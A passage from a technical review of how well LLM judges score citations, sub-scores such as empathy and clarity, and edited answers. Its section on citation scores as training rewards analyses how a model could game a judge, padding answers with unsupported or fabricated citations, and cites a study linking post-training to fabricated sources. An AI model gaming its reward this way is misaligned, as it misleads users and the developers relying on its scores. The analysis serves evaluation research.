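| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |

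All eight judges have a higher kappa on support than on relevance, although relevance looks easier by F1. A judge that called every source relevant would get an F1 of 2 × 0.793 / (1 + 0.793) = 0.88, higher than six of the eight models. On support, always answering "yes" would score only 0.31. Kappa corrects for the agreement a judge can get by always giving the same answer.

The relevance prompt is part of the cause. It tells the judge to check whether the page discusses the same topic as the claim, but also whether it provides "supporting information". A judge that applied the second criterion would reject the calculus textbook. All eight judges passed fewer sources than passed under the human-reviewed labels, and Leung and colleagues found that sources on the right topic with the wrong facts caused most of the disagreement about relevance. Developers who score the two questions separately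 also have to separate them in the prompts.

Leung and colleagues conclude that expensive judges aren't necessary. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, and the confidence intervals for F1 on support all overlapped. Their practical advice seems right, but the order of the top models is less certain. GPT-5-mini led on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 led on support, but both were among the six models that proposed the labels. On the 870 decisions where all six agreed, these two had already given the answer that the human then confirmed. On the 378 contested decisions, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Opus on support (0.780 to 0.672).

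Judge models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite kinds of error. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. We can use these rates and the F1 scores to calculate the share of unsupported claims each model accepted. About 115 of the 624 claims were supported, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 94 of them. For its F1 to be 0.671, it must also have accepted about 71 of the 509 unsupported claims.

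| Judge | F1 on support | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 18% | about 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 47% | about 2% |

A team that wants to find unsupported claims for an editor to fix would probably prefer GPT-OSS-120B and accept the false alarms. But if the system automatically deleted every claim this judge rejected, it would remove nearly half of the supported claims.

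### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues, from the same PwC group, had evaluated the citations in reports that 14 models wrote using web search. A program checked whether each link worked, and a judge model scored relevance and factual support.

| Model that wrote the reports | Link works | Relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
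| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and finds relevant pages would be falsely reassured. The exact percentages in the last column are less certain. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but does not report how often the reviewers agreed with it. If this judge rejected supported claims as often as the judges in the later benchmark did, the true rates would be higher than those reported. A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct its scores for them.

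Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls a model could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance hardly changed. They attribute the decline to information overload. A judge with constant error rates could not have produced it, since constant error rates make real differences look smaller. But the rule for pairing sentences with citations might have contributed. A model with many sources may combine several in one passage, and a claim that needs two pages to support it fails when checked against each page alone. Reading some of the failed claims from the longest searches would show how often this happened.

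### Checking whether a source exists

Checking whether a cited work exists can be harder than checking whether it supports the claim. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models 900 questions about law, science and medicine and collected the works they cited. A program looked up each citation in five databases of papers and court decisions. The lookup matched Naboulsi's own labels for only 46% of a pilot sample of 50 citations. It couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one that the databases don't cover.

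Adding a judge model with web search raised agreement on those 50 citations to 96%. But 44 of them were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. Naboulsi therefore labelled a harder sample of 150. On that sample, the combined system was right 72% of the time after weighting, compared with 55% for always answering "real".

When the judge overruled the databases and labelled a work real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. When it labelled a work fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60. The judge never saw another 20 citations because the databases had already found a match, but only 12 of them were right. A real title with another paper's authors can produce a match even though no such paper exists. One person assigned all the human labels, so it is unknown how often another careful reader would have disagreed.

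The judge also changed during the study. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of citations stayed about the same. Comparing models judged early with models judged late would therefore have shown a difference caused by the judge.

Naboulsi had planned a separate category for real works that don't support the claim, but the judged data contained no such cases. The study therefore measures only whether cited works exist, and its 46% isn't comparable with the 56% at TREC. At TREC, GPT-4o was given a short passage and judged how much of a sentence it supported. Naboulsi's checker had to search for a document, and a failed search can mean that the document is fake, behind a paywall or missing from the index. The task for Leung and colleagues' judges was easier than either of these in some respects, because they were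 given the page's text, chose between two labels and mostly saw errors inserted on purpose.

### Real law, wrongly applied

In legal writing, a source can exist and say roughly what the author claims without justifying the conclusion. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) scores three things for each citation in Chinese legal research reports. *Existence* means a checker can find the statute or case. *Fidelity* means the report describes it correctly, including its conditions and exceptions. *Applicability* means it supports the particular point. Suppose a report cites a real law that lets tenants withhold rent after giving written notice. The citation fails on fidelity if the report omits the notice requirement, and on applicability if the law covers only homes but the report uses it to advise a shop owner.

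A checker can look up a statute by its article number and a case by its docket number. The other two judgements require reading the law and the argument together. The benchmark multiplies the three scores for each citation and averages the products into a "Trust" score, so a citation that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall. A citation that scores 0.9 on all three gets 0.73.

A report with no citations gets a Trust score of 1, so a system can score high on Trust by citing very little. Farui, a legal product, had the highest Trust score of seven systems (0.91), but it covered only 40% of what the reports should have discussed and scored 0.03 for the amount of legal authority it provided. The final score therefore combines Trust with coverage and the amount of authority. Giving a Qwen model a case-search tool in addition to a statute-search tool raised its authority score from 0.34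 to 0.49 but lowered its Trust score from 0.80 to 0.74. A model revised a report better when it was told about all three kinds of failure than when sources that don't exist were only filtered out.

### Citation scores as training rewards

Developers increasingly train models to cite well by rewarding citations that a judge accepts. Leung and colleagues argue that in this training, which kind of error the judge tends to make matters more than its F1. The model learns to produce bad citations if the judge accepts them, and to hedge or stop citing if the judge rejects good ones. The researchers didn't train a model to test this, but the error rates of their judges show how it could happen.

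If the model earns one point for every citation the judge accepts and loses nothing for those it rejects, it can gain more by adding many unsupported citations than one supported one. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the model earns an average of 0.82 points for a supported citation and 0.14 for an unsupported one, so ten unsupported citations would earn it 1.4 points. With GPT-OSS-120B, ten unsupported citations would earn about 0.24 points, less than the 0.53 for one supported citation.

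Suppose the developer also subtracts a point for every rejected citation, to discourage padding. An unsupported citation then loses the model an average of 0.72 points under GPT-5.4-mini and 0.95 under GPT-OSS-120B. But a good citation gains it an average of only 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 points under GPT-OSS-120B. The stricter judge, though safer under the first reward, is nearly useless under this one because the model gains almost nothing by citing.

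Real training would probably turn out worse than these averages suggest, because a judge's errors are concentrated in certain kinds of claim, and a model could learn to write those. In Leung and colleagues' benchmark, the judges rejected almost all claims that stated the opposite of the truth but accepted about 14% of the subtlest alterations, such as partial truths.

Naboulsi's study shows that a reward computed without checking the sources would mostly favour answers with more citations. The study used a simple preference model based only on surface features of an answer, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible. It preferred the answers of a model that had been through post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant) to those of the raw model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference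 nearly disappeared (52%). When asked for sources, post-trained models also had a higher estimated chance of giving an answer with a fabricated citation, at 74% compared with 34% for raw models.

Naboulsi adds that this doesn't prove rewards caused the fabrication, since a model that follows instructions might invent sources because the user asked for some. Settling the question would require training the same model with different rewards. A developer who uses a citation score as a reward should have people check a sample of accepted and rejected citations throughout training, because error rates measured before training may not hold once the model has adapted to the judge.

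## Testing whether sub-scores measure different things

A judge model that scores several qualities might give a reply 8 for empathy, 8 for clarity and 9 for helpfulness. These sub-scores may measure three different qualities, or they may all reflect one overall rating of the reply, with a little variation. If they reflect one rating, the lower empathy score is not a good reason to make the chatbot warmer. The scores for a single reply can't show which explanation is right, so a developer has to check many replies to see whether the sub-scores ever diverge.

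The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this pattern in human ratings in 1920 and named it the halo effect. Sub-scores can also rise together because the qualities themselves are related. Clear advice, for example, is easier to follow, so it helps users more. Halo is only the correlation that the rater adds to the real correlation between the qualities. Nobody knows the real correlation exactly, which makes halo hard to measure.

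### Reading a table of correlations

Suppose a judge scores several hundred replies and its sub-scores correlate like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Empathy | Clarity | Helpfulness | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 11.4 |
| Clarity | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 8.2 |
| Helpfulness | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 13.0 |

The last column is the *variance inflation factor*, which measures how well the other sub-scores predict this one:

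VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one sub-score that a linear regression on the others explains. Empathy and clarity together explain 92.3% of the variation in helpfulness, so its VIF is 1 / (1 − 0.923) = 13.0. A common rule of thumb treats a VIF above 10, or an R² above 0.90, as serious overlap. This cut-off is arbitrary, since clarity falls below it with an R² of 0.88 despite overlapping with the other sub-scores almost as much.

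A single weighted average of the three sub-scores would capture about 96% of their total variation. Researchers call this *factor collapse*, where criteria that should be distinct behave like one underlying factor. The scores in the table fail a test of discriminant validity unless empathy, clarity and helpfulness really are almost the same thing in these replies.

The remaining 4% includes random error, so even less of it reflects real differences. If two sub-scores have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ and correlate at r₁₂, the reliability of the difference between them is

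r_D = ((r₁ + r₂)/2 − r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂)

assuming equal spread and independent errors. With an excellent reliability of 0.95 for both clarity and helpfulness, the result is (0.95 − 0.93) / (1 − 0.93) = 0.29. About 71% of the variation in the gap between the two scores would be error, so the developer should not read much into "clarity 8, helpfulness 9".

### When the questions overlap

Sub-scores can overlap because of the questions rather than the judge. Kumar and colleagues calculated VIFs for their human experts' ratings of supportive conversations and found values above 10 for all three Empathetic Dialogues questions and eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. Asking whether a reply would make someone feel "accepted" is close to asking whether it would make them feel "affirmed", so a judge that gives similar answers to both may be correct.

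Other figures from the study fit this explanation. On each of the six Perceived Empathy questions about how the recipient would feel, the experts' agreement with the crowd was between 0.14 and 0.20. On the other three, which cover emotional support, practical advice and effort, it was 0.33 or 0.34. If the six questions measure one quality, an average of all nine gives that quality two-thirds of the weight and practical advice one-ninth. Repeated questions can still make a single score more reliable, but they don't give separate scores for nine different qualities.

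The result for fluency, one of the Empathetic Dialogues questions, is harder to accept. A VIF above 10 would mean that an expert's empathy and relevance ratings nearly determined their fluency ratings, so two experts who agreed on empathy and relevance should roughly agree on fluency. Yet one pair had a weighted kappa of 0.62 on empathy and 0.58 on relevance but only 0.11 on fluency. Some of this gap could be due to one expert rating more harshly than the other.

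A high variance inflation factor (VIF) could also come from the software. A widely used Python function for VIF leaves out the regression's constant term unless the analyst adds it, and sub-scores then look redundant merely because their averages are high. Two unrelated sub-scores with averages of 4 and standard deviations of 0.5 would get a VIF of 33. Anyone who reports a VIF should also report the ordinary correlations.

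### Verdicts that the rubric doesn't explain

Chehbouni and colleagues cite earlier work in which judge models confused criteria such as fluency and relevance. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for the same problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. They asked the judge for verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, followed by an overall verdict, and included the instruction "Do not mix criteria while judging".

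They then measured *schematic adherence*, the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the judge's own criterion scores explain. The basic version fits a regression

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

where o is the overall verdict, f₁ to f₅ are the five criterion scores, the βs are weights and ε is what remains unexplained. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, and schematic adherence is the higher R² of the two.

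| Judge | Variation in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with written reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with written reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without | 87.4–90.5% |

Newer models have replaced all of these judges. Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained part as the judge departing from its rubric, but it could also come from the prompt. They prompted the judge to decide how much each criterion should matter for the task, while their regression uses the same weights for every task. A judge that put correctness first for a coding question and style first for a poem would be following instructions but would have lower schematic adherence.

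High schematic adherence doesn't by itself show that a judge scored the criteria separately. A judge with a complete halo effect would give the same verdict on all five criteria and overall, so its schematic adherence would be 100%. GPT-4o-mini's 74% could mean that it combined five separate judgements sensibly or that it mostly repeated one impression. Interpreting the figure therefore also requires the correlations between criteria.

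Those correlations were above 0.93 for most criteria, which Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse. Some of the correlation is probably real, because their sets of models included both OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and versions of GPT-4. OPT-125M's answers are likely to be less correct, less complete and worse written than GPT-4's, so even a judge that separated the criteria perfectly would produce high correlations. Comparing answers from models of similar quality would be a stricter test.

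Combining verdicts into a ranking can also hide incoherence. When Feuer and colleagues ran their regressions on the benchmark's rankings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the basic regression and 100% in the other. The 100% may be meaningless, because with five criteria that regression has 21 adjustable coefficients, enough to fit a ranking of a dozen models almost perfectly whatever the scores were.

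Zhu comes closest to replying, but discusses a different statistic from the study, Cronbach's alpha. Feuer and colleagues calculated it for each criterion to measure how consistently a judge's scores varied across questions. Zhu accepts that comparing judges on the same benchmark prevents differences between sets of answers from distorting the comparison. But repeating the same mistake can raise a judge's alpha, so the judge with the highest alpha isn't necessarily the most accurate. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on trusted labels, and the same check would help with correlations between criteria.

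*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) uses schematic adherence to measure hidden bias. It converts the result to √(1 − R²) and describes this as the fraction of variance from outside the rubric. For GPT-4o-mini, that gives 0.51, but the unexplained fraction of variance is 1 − R², which is 0.26. Calling all the unexplained variance bias also ignores random error and legitimate changes in weighting.

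### Do judge models show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined halo in twelve judge models that scored Brazilian school essays on five competencies. Raw correlations between the competency scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges, compared with 0.64 for the human scores. These correlations were of little use for detecting halo, because good writers tend to do well on all five competencies.

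Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then measured how the differences between actual and predicted scores correlated across competencies. They correlate positively if a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted on argument. This correlation, called *residual halo*, averaged 0.26 for the judges.

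Residual halo varied widely between judges that did about the same on the usual measure, correlation with human total scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had correlations of 0.51 and 0.50, but their residual halo was 0.15 and 0.49. A developer who compared only the correlations would not see that Nova 2 Lite's sub-scores were much less distinct.

For comparison, Sunkavalli calculated residual halo for trained people who had rated two sets of English essays. It was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other, and 0.15 when pooled. The judges' average was 0.116 above the pooled figure, just over the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had fixed in advance. That suggested the judges had excess halo, but they had rated Portuguese essays, not English ones.

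Sunkavalli then had eleven of the judges score the English essays on the same traits the trained raters had scored, and analysed the judges' and raters' scores together.

| English essays | Judges' residual halo | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the trained rater with the higher halo. The human ratings were unchanged, but their residual halo had risen from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59.

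The joint analysis probably exaggerates human halo. With eleven judge models and two people, the estimate of an essay's quality depends mostly on the judge models. A person who thinks more highly of an essay than they do will score it above the prediction on every trait, and the method counts that difference as halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that a different first result might not have prompted the second check. The study provides no credible evidence that judge models show more halo than trained people, and it doesn't establish that they show less.

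### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

When a judge scores every criterion in one reply, the earlier scores are in its context as it writes the later ones. Asking about each criterion in a separate call avoids this. Sunkavalli tried separate calls with six cheaper judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with declines for five of the six judges. But noisier scores would also correlate less with each other, so a developer should check that each separated sub-score agrees with human ratings of the same quality at least as well as before.

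*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes a direct test of accuracy, from September 2026. Three fast, lower-priced judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) scored nine sets of human-labelled material in both ways. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed the two methods to be within five percentage points of each other, and seven were inconclusive. The other four showed a difference:

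| Judge | Material | Accuracy with the whole rubric, compared with separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | Language learners' essays | +5.9 points |
| Gemini | Language learners' essays | +6.1 points |
| Luna | Long answers to everyday questions | −5.3 points |
| Gemini | Assistant replies | −4.5 points |

Only the two gains on essays remained significant after the study's main correction for 27 comparisons. Despite Luna's overall gain, its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%, while its accuracy on syntax rose from 13.2% to 30.6%. Seeing all the traits together may have led the model to give them more similar scores, which would improve accuracy on some traits and reduce it on others, but the study didn't test this explanation.

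Individual verdicts also differed between the two methods, on 24.3% of items for Luna, 22.6% for DeepSeek and 11.6% for Gemini. Some of that is ordinary variation. When the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric requests on a sample, 13.8% of Luna's verdicts changed, 12.1% of DeepSeek's and 7.4% of Gemini's. Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek.

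These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's, because a judge can match human labels accurately without separating the criteria. In the human labels for the assistant replies, correctness and overall helpfulness correlated at 0.94, so a judge could match both well with one general impression. Feuer and colleagues likewise found that judging criteria in isolation changed the absolute scores dramatically but left the ranking of models largely the same. A team that only needs a ranking can reasonably save money by scoring all the criteria in a single call, but separate calls are worth the extra cost when someone will act on the differences between sub-scores.

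### Checking a profile before using it

A developer can start by correlating the sub-scores on a few hundred replies from one chatbot, so that differences between chatbots don't inflate the correlations. Low correlations don't prove that the sub-scores are distinct, because random error lowers them too. If the rubric has several questions for each quality, the *heterotrait–monotrait ratio*, one of the measures that Feuer and colleagues used, corrects for this:

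HTMT = r_between / √(r_within,1 × r_within,2)

Suppose questions about empathy correlate with each other at 0.60, questions about clarity at 0.50, and questions from different groups at 0.52. Dividing the between-group correlation by the geometric mean of the two within-group correlations gives 0.52 / √(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.95. A ratio near 1 means that the two groups of questions are barely distinguishable, even though a correlation of 0.52 looks moderate on its own.

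The next step is to find out how strongly the qualities correlate for people. Human raters have halos too, so different people should rate each quality, one group scoring only empathy and another only clarity. One person's general impression then can't raise both scores. Suppose the two groups' averages correlate at 0.40, and the judge's scores correlate with them as follows:

| | Human empathy | Human clarity |
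|---|---|---|
| Judge's empathy score | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Judge's clarity score | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The judge's empathy score correlates almost as well with human clarity ratings (0.58) as with human empathy ratings (0.60). A developer who compares each judge score only with human ratings of the same quality would miss this, and the judge would seem to pass on both. If the human averages were reliable and the empathy score tracked clarity only because clear replies also tend to be empathic, the 0.58 should be closer to 0.24, which is 0.60 times the 0.40 correlation between human empathy and clarity ratings.

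Correlations can't show what causes the overlap, so the developer should also edit replies to change one quality at a time. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge changes its verdict if and only if a small edit changes the construct being scored. For the reply to the sleepless user, one edit could cut the sympathy and leave the advice alone. Another could rewrite the advice as a long, tangled sentence without changing its content or the sympathy.

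The developer should write down the expected score changes before running the judge. Confusingly written advice may reasonably score lower on helpfulness as well as clarity. But if empathy scores fall by nearly as much as clarity scores across many pairs of clear and confusing versions of the same advice, the empathy score probably reflects the judge's general impression of the response.

If the sub-scores still don't seem to measure different things after the developer has clarified the questions and tried scoring each one in its own call, merging them is more honest than publishing them individually. The merged score needs a name that fits what it measures, such as "overall quality of the reply", and a new comparison with human ratings.

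Rare but serious faults are an exception to the usual rule for merging scores. Suppose a safety score equals the empathy score on 99% of replies but is three points lower on the other 1%, which are warm but contain dangerous advice. If empathy has a standard deviation of one point and the dangerous replies are otherwise typical, the two scores correlate at 0.96 and the VIF is about 12. Under the usual rule, the developer would merge them and lose the only score that identifies the dangerous replies.

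## Testing whether a score responds to the quality and to nothing else

Sub-scores that vary separately may still fail to follow the qualities they name. The edits that help to separate them can also test a single score, and Chen and colleagues turn that test into two probabilities. For a judge J, a text x and its edited version x′, they define

S = P(J(x) = J(x′)) over edits that leave the quality unchanged

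R = P(J(x) ≠ J(x′)) over edits that change it

S is the judge's *invariance* and R is its *sensitivity*. A judge that gives every reply a 4 has S = 1 and R = 0, because no edit changes its score. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, and the average of S and R is 0.5 for each. Because the two probabilities come from separate sets of edits, any combination of values is possible. Showing that a judge ignores formatting and word order therefore doesn't establish its R, and a developer can't interpret a high R without also measuring S.

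### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues applied the test to one construct, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and an edit counted only if most of their labels matched its intended effect. The human labels matter because a model deciding which verdicts should change might make the same mistakes as the judges.

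Seven judges from other model families assessed the sentences in four domains. Each judge gave a grade, which Chen and colleagues turned into a verdict using their own cut-offs. A judge that changes its verdict readily will look sensitive, so they compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the edits that should have made no difference (S = 0.945) and after only 31.9% of those that should have (R = 0.319).

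The table illustrates six of the seven kinds of meaningful edit with an invented sentence: "A fixed waking time may help some adults with insomnia if they avoid naps." *Scope* edits make a claim cover more cases, while *strength* edits make it more definite about the same cases.

| Edit | Type | Changed words | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | "all adults" | 44.5% |
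| Extension to a neighbouring subject | Scope | "insomnia or jet lag" | 44.5% |
| Wider population | Scope | "some people" | 29.9% |
| Removed condition | Strength | (no mention of naps) | 37.9% |
| Added intensifier | Strength | "may substantially help" | 23.5% |
| Removed hedge | Strength | "helps" | 21.0% |

The judges' average sensitivity was 0.383 to scope edits and 0.262 to strength edits, a gap of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, though Llama 4 Scout's gap was only 0.003. Chen and colleagues had expected judges to miss strength edits because these often delete something and leave a fluent sentence. That explanation fits the removed hedges, but judges missed added intensifiers almost as often, even though those are visible in the text.

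The division into two types is also less clear than the averages suggest. Removing the condition about naps arguably widens the claim to cover people who nap, and judges noticed that edit more often than they noticed a wider population. Chen and colleagues afterwards tried another grouping, which separated changes to what a claim explicitly covers from changes to words such as "may" and "substantially". It explained 50% of the variation between kinds of edit, while the original grouping explained 40%. Chen and colleagues also state in their abstract that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they list that experiment in the paper as not yet run.

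The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models. The most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had 0.093, so the average of 0.319 is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform. It is even weaker evidence about empathy, which the study didn't cover. Developers who score citations have more reason to worry, because these judges were least sensitive to the kind of change a chatbot makes when it turns "may help" into "helps".

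Chen and colleagues believe they were the first to measure a judge's sensitivity, though others had come close. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, describe a 2024 benchmark called FBI, whose creators inserted faults of 22 kinds into answers and checked all 2,400 cases by hand. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should reverse a verdict with reformatted and paraphrased copies that shouldn't. Chen and colleagues add a comparison of how often the same judges change a verdict when they should and when they shouldn't, as decided by people.

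### Comparing an answer with itself

In the simplest invariance test, a judge compares two copies of the same answer to decide which is better. The only correct verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls any other verdict "dark current", after the current that flows through a light sensor in complete darkness.

The main experiment used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public set of answers labelled as better or worse. Two Qwen models each judged the tasks with a neutral prompt and with a stricter one. In all four combinations of model and prompt, the judge called a tie on all 102 pairs of identical answers. That is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the pairs are independent, a judge with a true error rate of 2.9% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 102 pairs (0.971¹⁰² ≈ 0.05).

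The same judges then chose between the better answer and a worse one of similar length. A tie counted as a failure.

| Judge | Neutral prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87% | 79% |

Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5's wrong choices fell from 35 to 16 in 204 comparisons, but its correct choices also fell, from 168 to 120, and its ties rose from 1 to 67. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong choice is than a tie. The test with identical pairs could not show this tradeoff, because a judge that always answers "tie" would pass it.

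Results on unusual inputs need to be reported separately. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or blank ones. Pooling them gives a false-preference rate of 67%, when the actual rates were 0% for ordinary answers and 100% for empty or blank ones. Rejecting empty replies before they reach the judge would prevent these false preferences.

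A judge that passes overall can also be weak in one area. Under the strict prompt, a newer judge, Qwen3.5-35B, matched the labels in 80% of comparisons across 485 further tasks. On tasks that test whether an answer follows precise instructions, it matched only 58 of 154 (38%).

### When an answer key rewards surface features

A judge that doesn't respond to the quality being scored may still be able to match many of the human labels, so comparing its scores with those labels won't necessarily expose the problem. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on public sets of labelled answers, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. For each pair of answers, the predictors had to pick the one the label favoured, so random guessing would be right half the time.

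| Label set | Labels that surface form predicted |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues describe this as 55% to 67% of the labels in five sets, but the range covers only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers, so it has no pairs to predict.

RewardBench shows how hard it is to stop length from predicting the preferred answer. It limited the length of the preferred answers so that a judge couldn't succeed by favouring long ones. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

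Agreement can still be meaningful despite these figures. People agreed with each other and with GPT-4 on more than 80% of the MT-Bench votes that Zheng and colleagues compared, excluding ties. That is well above 67%, although the figures cover different selections of votes. A judge that agreed with 70% of the votes, however, would have done little better than a predictor based on punctuation and length. The predictors also had an advantage because they were trained on labels from the same set. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could try a predictor on a different set, its kappa was only 0.16 and 0.11, so an off-the-shelf judge may not be able to use the same shortcuts.

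A predictable label isn't necessarily a bad one, because people may prefer longer answers when the extra length is useful. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether that explains the MT-Bench result. A developer can at least train the same kind of predictor on the team's own human ratings and report its accuracy alongside the judge's.

### Choosing between answers to one prompt

Differences between prompts can inflate agreement as well. Suppose a detailed message tends to get good replies and a vague one tends to get poor replies (the scores are invented):

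| Message | Reply | Human score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | A | 8 | 9 |
| Detailed | B | 9 | 8 |
| Vague | C | 2 | 3 |
| Vague | D | 3 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation over the four replies is 0.95, yet the judge scores the worse reply to each message higher. Subtracting each message's average from its scores leaves only the differences between replies to the same message. The human scores become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the judge's become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the correlation between them is −1.

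*Best-of-N selection*, where a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, depends entirely on this within-prompt correlation. In Landesberg's main experiment, the judge was GPT-5, and its picks achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in its scores and 81% of the variation in the reference labels. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time, which also made it harder to pick the better one.

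Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 prompts. The last column shows how much each judge's picks improved on random choice, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
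| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge's overall correlation is higher than its within-prompt correlation, but a strong judge can still choose well. The reference labels came from an earlier dataset, and Landesberg acknowledges that they only approximate true quality.

Easy comparisons make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the model was no better at telling the other answers apart. Adjusting the scores afterwards without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but the quality of the answers the judge picked stayed almost unchanged because the same answer still came first.

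Asking the judge to compare answers directly helped in some conditions. On 7,000 pairs of answers, it reduced GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised the improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the second figure. With four answers per prompt and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once. A team should therefore test selection with the number of answers and the budget it will use.

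The empathy kappas that Kumar and colleagues reported are also pooled over different conversations, so they don't show whether a judge could pick the kinder of two replies to the same person.

### An edit test for empathy

Editing a single reply avoids that problem, because the user's message stays the same. The chatbot's reply to the sleepless user is a suitable starting point: "I'm so sorry. Losing work you cared about hurts, and lying awake over it makes the days harder", followed by the tip about waking times. It scores 2 on the earlier 0–3 question about responding to feelings, for which the judge must ignore any advice. General sympathy alone would score 1, and a response to every feeling would score 3.

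| Edit | Example | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Add sympathy without understanding | Add "I'm really sorry to hear you're going through this." | Stays at 2 |
| Remove a correct reflection | Delete the sentence about losing work and lying awake | Falls to 1 |
| Replace it with sympathy of equal length | "Situations like this are hard, and I want you to know that I really care." | Falls to 1 |
| Add the missing reflection | Add "No wonder you feel useless after a blow like that." | Rises to 3 |
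| Change length only (longer) | Repeat the tip in different words | Stays at 2 |
| Change length only (shorter) | Cut the tip and the claim that follows it | Stays at 2 |

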